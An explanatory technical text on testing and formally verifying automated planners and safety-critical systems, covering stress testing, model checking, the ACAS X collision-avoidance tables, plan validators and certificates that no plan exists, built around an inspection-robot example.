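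Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures instead of estimating how often failures happen. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the charge used by each move, sensor errors and people's movements. Its score rises when a run violates the requirement and falls when the disturbances are improbable. Over many runs, it learns to find likely failures, which engineers can replay and study. The method can work without access to the planner's code, but it needs a realistic model of the disturbances. If it finds no failure, the search may have missed one.

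Waymo has used past accidents to concentrate its tests on rare events. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. A few dozen such reconstructions can test situations that would take many millions of miles of ordinary driving to encounter. But they cover only the ways people crash, so they cannot reveal a mistake that no human driver would make.

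### When earlier runs stop counting

The zero-failure bound assumes runs are independent. If 10,000 simulated missions use only 100 different maps, and failure depends mainly on the map, the tester has about 100 independent results. The bound is then 3% per mission instead of 0.03%. Running a deterministic planner 10,000 times on the same problem amounts to one test.

The planner must also stay the same. Suppose the homing planner completes 10,000 missions from a charge of 10, and an update then turns it into the shortcut planner. Strictly, the count goes back to zero, because none of those runs came from the new program. Another 10,000 missions from the same starting charge would not reveal the fault either, since the new rule applies only at B with a charge of 5.

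If the battery later ages until a full charge is 9, the robot reaches that state and breaks the charge rule on every mission. The 20,000 passing runs did not expose this failure because none of them used a weak battery.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company argues that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing them by version would leave too few miles per version for a reliable comparison. It approves each new release by separate tests and analysis. The total therefore describes the fleet's history better than it describes the latest release. It is also less informative about new surroundings, because the comparison covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snowfall. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service because it needed to improve how the cars handle construction sites.

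Bayesian methods let engineers keep some of the earlier evidence after a small change to a planner. Before testing, engineers use what they know to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, and they revise these probabilities after each run. For example, if they are 90% sure that a planner has no fault, and think that any fault would cause one failure in 1,000 missions, then 3,000 passing missions should make them about 99.5% sure that it has none. If they are also 95% sure that an update adds no fault, they can start testing the new version about 94.5% sure that it has no fault.

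In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on the System Safety mailing list, a contributor proposes this approach as a more realistic version of Kalra and Paddock's calculation, since nobody would put a car on the road without other grounds for thinking it safe. The contributor and colleagues later extended their method to changes in the car or its use, but they still find strong claims hard to prove because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. The planner example has the same weakness. If a fault would cause only one failure in a million missions, 3,000 passes raise the engineers' confidence only from 90% to 90.03%.

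Another Bayesian technique counts each old run as a fraction of a new one. If an update seems minor, engineers might give 10,000 earlier missions a weight of 0.2, so they count as 2,000 and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.15%. Engineers have to choose the weight by examining what changed, because data from the old version cannot supply it. For a robot that switches to the shortcut planner as its battery ages, the right weight is zero.

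## How does the cost grow when every state must be covered?

Model checking would find the shortcut planner's fault if the chosen starting states included a charge of 9, because it covers every run that can follow from those states, not just a sample. It can also show whether the robot returns to the dock infinitely often, which no log can show. Model checking is difficult because of the number of states it must cover.

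### Searching and storing every state

The simplest kind, explicit-state model checking, searches the model and stores each state that it reaches. For a rule about single states, such as the charge rule, it follows these steps:

1. Put the starting state in a store of visited states and on a list of states to examine.
2. Take the next state from the list. If it breaks the rule, stop and return the actions that led to it.
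3. Otherwise, compute the result of every action whose preconditions hold. Add each result that is not yet in the store to both the store and the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. The rule then holds in every reachable state.

If the checker examines states in the order it found them, it returns a counterexample of the shortest possible length. For the inspection robot, that length is three moves, such as driving to B, then to C, then back to B. To confirm a rule that holds, the checker must examine every reachable state. From the dock with a charge of 10, the robot can reach 71 of the model's 132 states. It can't reach the others, such as being at B with a charge of 9.

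A transition is one action applied in one state. The checker examines each state once and computes each transition once, so its running time is proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. If the requirement concerns the order of events, the checker runs a monitor's automaton alongside the model and searches pairs of model and automaton states. This multiplies the running time by at most the number of automaton states.

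A liveness property needs a different search, because only an infinite run can violate it. In a model with finitely many states, every infinite run revisits some state, so the checker looks for a path that leads into a loop. For "the robot returns to the dock infinitely often", the checker could report a run in which the robot drives to B, C and B, then uses its last unit of charge on an inspection. No action is possible after that, so the run repeats its last state forever.

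For general linear temporal logic, the checker builds an automaton that accepts the runs that violate the formula. With *m* operators, this automaton can have on the order of 2^*m* states, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the model times the size of the automaton. Ten operators could multiply the work by about a thousand, whereas they multiply the work of checking one trace by only about ten. Most formulas that engineers write produce automata much smaller than this worst case.

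Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues (2008), in *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL*, studied which operators make it hard to decide whether a model has a run that satisfies a given formula. Deciding whether some run eventually reaches at least one state on a list is easy, because the checker can look for each state separately. Deciding whether a single run eventually reaches every state on a long list is NP-hard, because a choice that leads to one state may rule out another.

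### State explosion

With *n* sites, the inspection robot's model has up to

(*n* + 1) × 11 × 2ⁿ

states. A plan that recharges after every site except the last has 4*n* − 1 actions. The table compares the two, with search times for a checker that examines a million states a second:

| Sites | States (at most) | Actions in the plan | Time to search every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 132 | 7 | About 0.0001 seconds |
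| 10 | 123,904 | 39 | 0.12 seconds |
| 20 | 242 million | 79 | 4 minutes |
| 30 | 366 billion | 119 | 4.2 days |
| 40 | 496 trillion | 159 | 16 years |
| 50 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 199 | 20,000 years |

Each new site adds four actions to the plan but slightly more than doubles the number of states. This growth, called state explosion, comes from combining independent facts, so it affects almost any model with many parts.

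Restricting the search to reachable states helps little, because about 63% of the states are reachable when there are 30 sites. Memory is often a tighter limit than time. A state with 30 sites fits into 39 bits, but the reachable states would still fill more than a terabyte. The times in the table are also too low, because the robot can have up to 31 actions in one state, and the checker has to compute the result of each.

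### Is there a method that is always fast?

Checking whether any sequence of actions can break the charge rule is itself a planning problem, with breaking the rule as the goal. Shrinah and Eder describe earlier work that uses planners as verification tools in this way. Results on the difficulty of planning therefore also apply to verification.

In the early 1990s, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The input here is the model's description, which is short even when the model's state space is enormous.

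To see why so little memory is enough, suppose we want to know whether the robot can get from state *s* to state *t* in at most 2ᵏ steps. We can try every state *u* as a midpoint, and check whether the robot can get from *s* to *u* and from *u* to *t* in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each. We can split each of these questions in the same way. With 30 sites, there are at most 39 levels of splitting, and the computer stores one 39-bit midpoint for each, which takes less than 200 bytes. But it may have to try 366 billion midpoints at every level, so the method would take vastly longer than the ordinary search.

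Planning is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. The proof turns any computation with limited memory into a planning problem. Each memory cell becomes a set of facts and each step of the computation becomes an action, so a plan exists exactly when the computation answers "yes". A planner that was fast on every model could therefore quickly find the answer to any of these computations, which most researchers believe is impossible.

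This result is about the hardest models. The robot's model has a simple structure, and a person can see without searching that a robot away from the dock with a charge of 1 will never get home. Practical methods try to exploit such structure.

### Checking only the plans that reach the goal

Shrinah and Eder narrow the search to action sequences that achieve a given goal. Let *p* be the condition that must always hold and *g* the goal. They give the model checker the requirement

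*p*′ = ¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*),

which forbids any run that at some point breaks *p* and at some point reaches *g*. A counterexample to *p*′ is therefore a run that does both. They also add "the goal has not yet been reached" to the preconditions of every action. This stops each run at the goal, so the checker cannot return a run that completes the mission and breaks the rule afterwards.

Their main example is a diver who has to photograph a place in an underwater cave and return to the surface. Each swim and each photograph uses up one oxygen tank. The safety property is that the diver never drowns, which happens if there is no full tank at hand anywhere but at the entrance. Four versions of the check gave these results:

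| Version of the check | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Safety property only | The diver takes one tank, swims into the cave and has no oxygen left |
| Safety property, with the photograph as the goal | The diver takes two tanks, swims in, takes the photograph and cannot get back |
| Safety property, with the photograph and the return as the goal, but no change to the actions | The diver completes the mission, goes back into the water and drowns |
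| As above, with every run stopped at the goal | None, after an exhaustive search |

A sound planner with the full goal would not produce the sequences in the first two rows, and it would stop before the end of the third. Shrinah and Eder found a similar problem in a published study. Its planner had to schedule five activities that produce data, but the model checker returned a schedule with only four, which no planner with that goal could have produced.

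When the goal includes returning to the dock, the same check finds no counterexample to the inspection robot's charge rule. This result does not cover the shortcut planner, which is unsound from a starting charge of 9 and so can return sequences that never reach the goal.

Shrinah and Eder measured how much computation their method needs on two artificial models. They ran both models with the model checker Spin and with MIPS-XXL, a planner that searches for a plan that reaches the goal but violates the safety property. They counted the states each tool evaluated, since running times depend on the computer. The first model has four variables with 32 values each, and the second has five with 16 values each, so both have 1,048,576 combinations. They chose these sizes to stay within 10 GB of memory. Each action raises or lowers one variable by one, and the goal and the safety property depend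 on only one "critical" variable.

In the first experiment, the goal was for the critical variable to reach 14, and the position of the error varied from 1 to 31. When the error came before the goal, the goal constraint added states because the check had to continue past the error until it also found a way to the goal. An ordinary check stops at the error. When the error came after the goal, the constrained check had to search every reachable state before it could report that no valid counterexample exists. An ordinary check would have stopped at the error, even though no plan for this goal contains it.

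The second experiment had no error and varied the goal depth from 1 to 14. Here the constraint reduced the number of states in Spin, because the search did not continue past the goal. The reduction was largest when the goal was a few steps away. With MIPS-XXL, the constraint reduced the number of states only up to a goal depth of three. MIPS-XXL adds an automaton for the safety property to the model, and beyond that depth the extra states outweighed the reduction.

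Shrinah and Eder expect that many applications have few enough goals to check every one individually. However, a robot with 30 sites could receive over a billion different goals of the form "inspect these sites and return". The diver results from Spin also depend on a translation of the planning model into Spin's language, and they did not verify that translation.

The method is meant only for planners that never include superfluous actions. Stopping each run at the goal removes such actions after the goal but not before it. Suppose the robot only has to inspect B and C, without returning. The direct plan ends with a charge of 2 and obeys the rule. If the robot inspects B twice before driving to C, it ends with a charge of 1, and the checker can return this plan as a counterexample. So the method can still raise false alarms for these planners.

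### Handling many states at once

Symbolic model checking stores sets of states as formulas or diagrams instead of listing their members. The classic diagram is the binary decision diagram (BDD), a flowchart that tests one bit of the state at a time and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". It merges identical parts and leaves out bits that make no difference. For example, with 30 sites, the set "at the dock with a charge of 10, whatever has been inspected" contains about a billion states, but its diagram tests only the nine bits for location and charge. The checker computes the successors of a whole set in one operation and repeats this until no new states appear.

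*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) applies binary decision diagrams to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones in the ACAS X family. The system has five tables, one for each piece of advice it could have given last. Each table covers about 90 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds and time, and takes up 944 MB. The diagrams give exactly the same advice in 1.8 to 2.8 MB. They leave out the numerical scores behind the advice, so Boniol and colleagues consider about 94 MB a fairer table size for comparison.

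The diagrams are small because neighbouring states usually have the same advice. Their size also depends on the order in which they test the bits. One diagram had 902,180 nodes with the obvious order and 483,638 after a program searched for a better one. For some functions, such as the middle bit of the product of two numbers, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of bits whatever the order, so the method can fail on a model that multiplies changing quantities.

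To check a requirement, Boniol and colleagues combined a table's diagram with one for the situations the requirement covers and one for the advice it forbids. If no state satisfies all three, the requirement holds throughout the table. They tried ten requirements from earlier work on neural-network approximations of the tables, and four failed in at least one table. Every counterexample was a real entry in the original tables. The check cannot establish whether the tables or the requirements are at fault.

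The check also treats each state separately, without following the aircraft through an encounter. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) does follow the aircraft, and it found a case where a neural-network version advises a turn back into the other aircraft's path.

### Leaving states out

Partial-order reduction saves work when the order of some actions makes no difference. Suppose ten robots, each with its own battery, inspect ten different sites, one site per robot. The inspections can happen in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 states. If the requirement does not depend on the order, the checker can follow a single order, which passes through 11 states.

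In exchange, the checker can no longer test requirements that depend on the skipped states, such as "robot 2 finishes before robot 3", or most requirements with the "next" operator. It must also establish in advance that the actions do not affect each other. If the robots share one charger, their visits to it can conflict, and the checker must consider different orders. The method helps very little with a single robot, because each action depends on the robot's location and charge after the previous one.

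Abstraction replaces the model with a simpler one that permits at least the same behaviour. For the inspection robot, we could reduce the location to "dock" or "away" and drop the record of inspected sites. This leaves 2 × 11 = 22 states for any number of sites. In this small model, a robot that is away with a charge below 2 can never return to the dock. Everything the full model permits is also possible in the small one, so the same is true with 50 sites. A plan that ends at the dock therefore cannot break the charge rule in any state that the model records, although the charge may still dip below 2 between states on the drive home. In the models from Shrinah and Eder's experiments, only the critical variable matters, so an abstraction could reduce a million states to 32 or 16.

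The simpler model may also permit behaviour that the full one does not. Suppose we want to show that the robot cannot complete a mission with 50 sites without recharging. The 22-state model does not record inspections, so it allows a run in which the mission is complete after a single trip. Counterexample-guided refinement rules out such false counterexamples automatically. The tool replays the run in the full model, finds that it fails because the robot has not inspected B, adds the missing detail to the simpler model and searches again. Here it needs to add the details of only two sites, since even two inspections and the trip home use more than 10 units. The refined model has 4 locations (dock, B, C and elsewhere), 11 charge levels and 4 combinations of inspected sites, or 176 states.

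Refinement does not help if the requirement depends on every detail. To show that the robot must recharge at least 49 times, the tool might have to restore the record of all 50 sites, which brings back the original model. A person might notice that the sites are interchangeable and record only how many the robot has inspected. The model then needs the robot's type of location (dock, inspected site or uninspected site), its charge and the count, which gives at most 3 × 11 × 51 = 1,683 states. This simplification fails if one site is farther from the dock than the others.

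Bounded model checking searches only for violations within *k* steps. It encodes "there is a run of at most *k* steps that breaks the requirement" as a logical formula and passes it to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. It does not store visited states, so it can find short counterexamples in models far too large to search completely. For the robot with 30 sites, a bound of three steps is enough to find a violation of the charge rule, and the formula needs only 156 bits to describe the run's four states.

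If the solver finds nothing, the result covers only runs of up to *k* steps. If the battery lost capacity after its 200th recharge, a search limited to 100 steps could not find the consequences. To cover every run, *k* must be large enough to reach every reachable state. With 30 sites, this takes at least 119 steps, because the robot cannot finish its mission in fewer. Engineers often do not know how large *k* must be for a real model, and the formula usually becomes harder to solve as *k* grows.

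### The ACAS X tables

The version of ACAS X for airliners, which advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, has a much larger table than the one for drones. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that the system's designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action has possible outcomes with given probabilities. A collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing advice carries a small one. A program then computes the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each state. Because this method balances safety against unnecessary alerts, it does not guarantee that the advice is safe in every state.

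In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team to check version 13 of the table. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each state in the table can lead to infinitely many flight paths because pilots may respond more or less strongly. The researchers therefore derived a formula for when a given piece of advice is safe, rather than following every path.

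Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The slowest permitted response is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of *g* until the aircraft reaches that rate. If the pilot responds at once, this path gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. Every other permitted path is at least as high, so the advice is safe if the aircraft start more than about 6,100 feet apart. The general formula covers other speeds, heights and advice in the same way, and an extended version allows for a delayed response. Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that advice meeting the formula never leads to a near collision in their model.

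Checking one table entry then takes only some arithmetic. They did this for every entry that the formula covers and counted a counterexample whenever the table's advice failed the formula but some other advice would have met it:

| | Pilot responds at once | Pilot responds after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| States examined | 648,591,384,375 | 648,591,384,375 |
| Counterexamples | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) |
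| All other states | 97.6% | 97.7% |

The 97% in the last row includes both states where the advice is provably safe and states where no available advice is safe, for example because the aircraft are already too close. It is therefore not the share of states in which the table is safe.

In one counterexample, an aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They would have passed safely, but the table's advisory to the first pilot is to stop climbing, which leads to a near collision about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to an inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing, and the developers began to correct it.

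Many other counterexamples were less serious than they looked. The formula assumes that the pilot follows the first advice forever, but ACAS X can revise its advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore allows for a later correction. Checking the table under 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each. The number of counterexamples fell from billions to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on the combination. In a further 11 to 14 billion states, no available advice met the new conditions. Those conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so not all of the remaining counterexamples are dangerous. The developers received a set of them as test cases. Simulation had independently revealed one of the unexpected behaviours,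 in which advice to stop climbing leads to a near collision.

Jeannin and colleagues call this comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because real encounters almost always fall between the table's entries. In those cases, ACAS X interpolates the scores of the surrounding entries and gives the highest-scoring advice, which may be advice that none of those entries would give. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one entry and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" each score 5 and "level off" still scores 6, so ACAS X advises "level off", which a check of the two entries would not have tested.

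The comparison also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and it ignores adjustments ACAS X makes during flight, such as those for nearby ground. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed the straight-line assumption. They treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre independently, and prove under what conditions the other pilot can still avoid a collision. The intruder's acceleration must be limited, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. They still consider direct verification of the system infeasible, because its main table has 29,212,664 regions between entries and at least half a trillion cases.

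Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) applied probabilistic model checking to a decision process like the one behind the table. This method gives the probability of undesirable events, but it relies on the designers' assumptions about how aircraft move, and engineers would have to repeat the whole analysis for each new version. The safe-region formulas do not depend on the version, so only the comparison with the table needs repeating, though the counts for version 13 do not carry over to any later table. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next collision-avoidance standard in September 2018.

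## Is it enough to check each answer, or must the planner itself be verified?

Engineers can leave the planner unexamined and check each plan before the machine carries it out. This avoids rechecking every state for each new version of the planner. If the checker accepts only plans that are valid in the domain model, and the executive runs only plans the checker has accepted, then every plan that runs is valid in that model, whatever bugs the planner has. This argument assumes nothing about the planner, so it still holds after an update, whereas a count of successful runs would have to restart from zero.

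This arrangement makes the shortcut planner harmless, provided the planner submits its whole plan before the robot moves. From a starting charge of 9, the plan ends with the robot at C instead of at the dock, so a validator rejects it. If the planner releases one action at a time, the checker allows the drive to C because the robot has enough charge for it. The robot then arrives with a charge of 2, which is too little to drive anywhere.

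The checker must also be correct, which is why researchers have built verified plan validators. It must test the charge rule as well as the goal, and nothing may change the plan between the check and the run. Even then, a plan checker leaves several of the planner's faults untouched:

| Fault in the planner | Effect on the robot | What the plan checker does |
|---|---|---|
| It reports that no plan exists when one does | Stays at the dock with a mission it could have completed | Nothing, because there is no plan to replay |
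| It returns a wasteful plan | Makes extra trips and wears out its battery | Accepts the plan, which is valid |
| It answers late or never | Waits | Nothing |
| It returns an invalid plan | Has no plan | Rejects the plan, but does not supply another |

The last two rows require a timer and a fallback. The first two concern claims about all possible plans, so they require a different kind of evidence.

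Planners do sometimes wrongly report that no plan exists. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, compared the established planner Madagascar with a verified program. In at least 24 problems, Madagascar ruled out plans of a certain length although such plans existed, because it wrongly treated some actions as unable to happen together. For a delivery robot, such an error means a missed delivery. It is more serious when engineers use a planner to search for violations of a rule, because they then take "no plan exists" to mean that the rule always holds.

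### Proving that no plan exists

A certificate is extra output from which a small independent checker can confirm that an answer is right. A plan is its own certificate. For the answer "no plan exists", Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert proposed in 2017 that the planner output a set of states *S* with three properties:

- The starting state is in *S*.
- Every action that is possible in a state of *S* leads to a state of *S*.
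- No state in *S* satisfies the goal.

A machine that starts in *S* can never leave it, so it can never reach the goal.

Suppose the inspection robot's battery has aged until a full charge is 6. There is only one site, B, and the robot has to inspect it and return to the dock. If it inspects B, it has a charge of 2 left, which is too little to drive home. It can also drive to B and back without inspecting anything, recharge, and repeat this forever, so trying longer and longer plans would never settle the matter. A certificate with six states does:

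| State in *S* | Possible actions and their results |
|---|---|
| Dock, charge 6, B not inspected | Move: B, charge 3, not inspected. Recharge: no change |
| B, charge 3, not inspected | Move: dock, charge 0, not inspected. Inspect: B, charge 2, inspected |
| Dock, charge 0, not inspected | Recharge: dock, charge 6, not inspected |
| B, charge 2, inspected | Inspect again: B, charge 1, inspected |
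| B, charge 1, inspected | Inspect again: B, charge 0, inspected |
| B, charge 0, inspected | None |

The first row is the starting state. Every result in the right-hand column also appears in the left-hand column. The goal requires the robot to be at the dock with B inspected, and no row has both. The reader has therefore verified, without trusting any planner, that the problem has no solution.

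With 50 sites, the set has far too many states to list, but it can still be described briefly. A state is "stranded" if the robot is away from the dock with a charge of at most 2. It is "fruitless" if nothing has been inspected and the robot is either at the dock or has a charge of at most 3. The set *S* contains all stranded and all fruitless states. A stranded robot can only inspect, which leaves it stranded. A fruitless robot that moves or recharges stays fruitless, and one that inspects a site becomes stranded. No state in *S* has the robot at the dock with anything inspected. *S* contains about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ states. Many can never occur, such as having inspected all 50 sites with a charge of 2, but including them is harmless and keeps the description simple.

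A computer checks such a certificate by testing whether one description implies another. This can be very slow for arbitrary logical formulas, so Eriksson, Röger and Helmert restricted the descriptions to forms with fast tests, including binary decision diagrams.

### A proof in small steps

One set with one description is often awkward for a planner to produce. The planner may have given up on some states because the battery was too low and on others because a door had locked for good. In 2018, the same three researchers introduced a proof system that can combine such reasons. They call a set of states dead if no plan passes through any state in it. The main rules are:

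- The empty set is dead.
- The union of two dead sets is dead, and so is any subset of a dead set.
- A set is dead if every action from it leads back into the set or into a dead set, and any goal states in it are dead.
- If the starting state is dead, no plan exists.

Further rules allow reasoning backwards from the goal. For the robot with 50 sites, the proof takes three steps. The stranded states are dead, because none satisfies the goal and every action from them leads to another stranded state. The fruitless states are dead, because none satisfies the goal and every action from them leads to a fruitless or stranded state. The starting state is fruitless, so it is dead too.

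The checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from a rule and tests the basic facts, such as where an inspection can lead. It needs no information about how the planner found the proof. However, programmers have to make the planner record a reason each time it discards part of the search, which takes extra work and computing time.

### Proving that a plan is the cheapest

To certify that a plan is optimal, the planner has to show that no cheaper plan exists. One way is to give every state a number that is at most the cost of reaching the goal from there. Take the robot with its original battery and the task of inspecting only B and returning, and let every action cost 1:

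| State | Number |
|---|---|
| At the dock, B not inspected | 3 |
| At B, not inspected | 2 |
| At B, inspected | 1 |
| At the dock, B inspected | 0 |

Every plan must bring the number from 3 to 0, and no action lowers it by more than 1, so every plan needs at least three actions. The plan "drive to B, inspect, drive back" has three, so it is optimal. If actions have different costs, the checker tests that no action lowers the number by more than that action's cost.

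This is closely related to a certificate of unsolvability. If the robot has a budget of two actions, the problem becomes unsolvable, and the numbers define a suitable closed set, which contains every combination of state and remaining budget in which the budget is below the state's number. In 2023, Esther Mugdan, Remo Christen and Eriksson published one method that uses such a reduction to unsolvability and another that adds costs to the proof rules. In their experiments, checking optimality took noticeable extra computation but was practical.

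### Problems with durations

When actions take time and overlap, it is harder to record the argument that a problem is unsolvable. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, note that the best temporal planners would need substantial changes to produce short certificates. They instead translate the planning problem into a form that an existing certifying tool can handle.

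One of their examples is a dark cellar with three broken fuses and one match. The match burns for 5 seconds, mending a fuse takes 2 seconds, and the person has only one free hand. Mending all three fuses takes at least 6 seconds of light, so no plan exists. Their program establishes this in four stages:

1. A grounder fills in the variables, turning "mend fuse *x*" into a separate action for each fuse.
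2. An encoder translates the result into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks.
3. The model checker TChecker searches the automata and outputs a certificate that they cannot reach the goal.
4. A certificate checker tests that output.

The encoder makes one automaton for each action, with locations for "inactive", "starting", "running" and "ending", and a main automaton that tests the goal. Each action has clocks that measure the time since it last started and since it last ended. Each fact has a counter that counts the running actions that depend on it. While someone is mending a fuse, the counter for "the match is burning" is above zero, so no action may put the match out.

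Wang and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle/HOL that if the planning problem has a valid plan, the automata have a run that reaches the goal. So if the automata cannot reach the goal, there is no plan. But the automata may also have a run that matches no valid plan, because they check a numerical condition only at the start and end of an action, even if it must hold throughout. The program will then fail to certify some unsolvable problems, but it will never certify a solvable one as unsolvable.

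Numerical quantities also need finite limits, because planning with unlimited quantities is undecidable, meaning that no program can always determine whether a plan exists. The encoder computes an interval for each quantity by applying the actions repeatedly and widening the interval until it stops growing. The interval for the inspection robot's charge is 0 to 10, because no move or inspection can begin without enough charge to complete it. The encoder rejects problems with division or with fractional quantities other than fixed durations.

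Bugs in TChecker cannot make a certified answer wrong. But nobody has verified the grounder. If it left out the action "recharge", the program could correctly certify that the remaining problem has no solution, even though the robot's real problem has one. The user also has to trust the program that reads the input file, Isabelle's core, the code generator, the compiler and the hardware.

The proofs and definitions take about 43,000 lines. Wang and Abdulaziz report that AI models wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the method to numerical quantities. A faulty proof would not pass Isabelle's checks, whoever wrote it. But Isabelle cannot check whether a definition matches what people mean by a valid plan, and the AI-written part includes about 800 lines on the meaning of numerical planning problems. A person has to read the definitions that the final theorem depends on.

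They tested the program on 397 unsolvable problems, with limits of 30 minutes and 48 GB of memory for each, and compared it with unverified tools. The table gives the number of problems that each tool proved unsolvable:

| Problem family | Problems | Verified pipeline | nuXmv | TAMER | OPTIC | UPPAAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mending fuses by matchlight | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Synchronising jobs | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
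| Treating items in sequence | 12 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Robots moving pallets, higher battery level | 128 | 0 | 22 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Robots moving pallets, lower battery level | 240 | 68 | 112 | 88 | 100 | 54 |
| Total | 397 | 75 | 146 | 112 | 106 | 66 |

The TAMER column shows results for the better of its two search methods. The verified pipeline solved 19% of the problems, slightly more than UPPAAL and about half as many as nuXmv. The pipeline ran out of time on 176 problems, ran out of memory on 135, and crashed or gave no verdict on the remaining 11. The comparison is not exact, because some tools worked from a different description of the same problems.

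Like the inspection robot, the pallet robots have a battery that limits how far they can travel. nuXmv does well on these problems because it looks for a general relation between battery level and distance instead of listing states. OPTIC recognised 101 of them as unsolvable just by finding that no robot had enough charge to make its first move. A certifying tool that used arguments like these could presumably solve more problems, but someone would have to build a verified checker for those arguments.

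### Why some certificates must be long

Better certificate formats can help with many problems, but probably no format gives short certificates for all of them. If every unsolvable classical planning problem had a certificate whose length and checking time were polynomial in the size of the problem, then the question "is this problem unsolvable?" would be in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence.

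Deciding that a planning problem is unsolvable is PSPACE-complete, just like deciding that a plan exists, because a program that answers one question with limited memory also answers the other. Every problem in PSPACE can therefore be translated efficiently into a question about unsolvability. If every unsolvable planning problem had a short proof that could be checked in polynomial time, all of PSPACE would be in NP. NP is contained in PSPACE, so the two classes would be equal. Most researchers believe they are not, although nobody has proved it.

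The argument covers every possible certificate format, including those not yet invented, but it does not rule out short certificates for particular problems, such as the two definitions that dealt with 50 sites. It also applies to evidence that a plan exists, and plans can be very long, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In practice, people usually want plans short enough to carry out, whereas the shortest proof that no plan exists may be enormous even for an ordinary problem.

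### Planners proved correct as programs

A planner with a correctness proof does not need to justify each answer separately. Abdulaziz and Kurz give the limit on certificates as one reason to verify planners. Their own planner uses the same technique as bounded model checking, with the question "is there a plan of at most *h* actions?" encoded as a formula for a satisfiability solver. The formula has a variable for each fact at each time step and one for each action at each step. It requires that:

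- the facts at step 0 match the starting state, and those at step *h* satisfy the goal;
- an action happens only if its preconditions hold, and its effects hold at the next step;
- a fact changes only if some action changes it;
- actions that interfere with each other do not happen at the same step.

The theorem has two parts. Any solution of the formula translates back into a valid plan, and if a plan of at most *h* actions exists, the formula has a solution. Madagascar's bug violated the second part. A "no" answer rules out plans of every length only if *h* is large enough. For the original inspection robot with two sites, *h* = 70 is enough, because the robot has 71 reachable states and a shortest plan never visits a state twice.

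Even this planner relies partly on checking answers, because its satisfiability solver, Kissat, is unverified. If Kissat returns a solution, verified code checks it before extracting the plan. If Kissat reports that no solution exists, it must supply a certificate, which a verified checker tests. Abdulaziz and Kurz cite two results that explain this choice. A verified satisfiability solver was 10 to 100 times slower than MiniSat, an unverified one, but a verified checker for "no solution" certificates was faster than the standard unverified checker.

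The theorem assumes a well-formed problem without conditional effects, such as "the robot gets wet if it is raining". It applies to problems that another program, Fast Downward's translator, has grounded, so a bug in that program could still produce a wrong answer to the original problem. The theorem guarantees that any answer the planner gives is right, but it sets no limits on time or memory, so the planner may not give one.

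In tests with 30 minutes and 8 GB for each formula, this happened often. Computing the formula took about ten times as long as in Madagascar, and the verified encoder frequently ran out of memory. These are the numbers of formulas that Kissat settled in some of the problem families:

| Problem family | Plan found, Madagascar | Plan found, verified | No plan of that length, Madagascar | No plan of that length, verified |
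|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 986 | 358 | 1,031 | 452 |
| Rover | 270 | 233 | 172 | 121 |
| Satellite | 46 | 34 | 20 | 20 |
| Pegsol | 114 | 3 | 200 | 237 |
| Barman | 20 | 0 | 208 | 34 |

Madagascar's count of "no plan" answers for Rover may include false ones, because Rover is one of the problem families in which the bug appeared. Once the formulas were generated, Kissat usually solved the verified program's faster than Madagascar's. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from the programming style that made the proof manageable, such as storing data in balanced trees instead of arrays. The verified program has about 1,200 lines, and its proof has 17,500.

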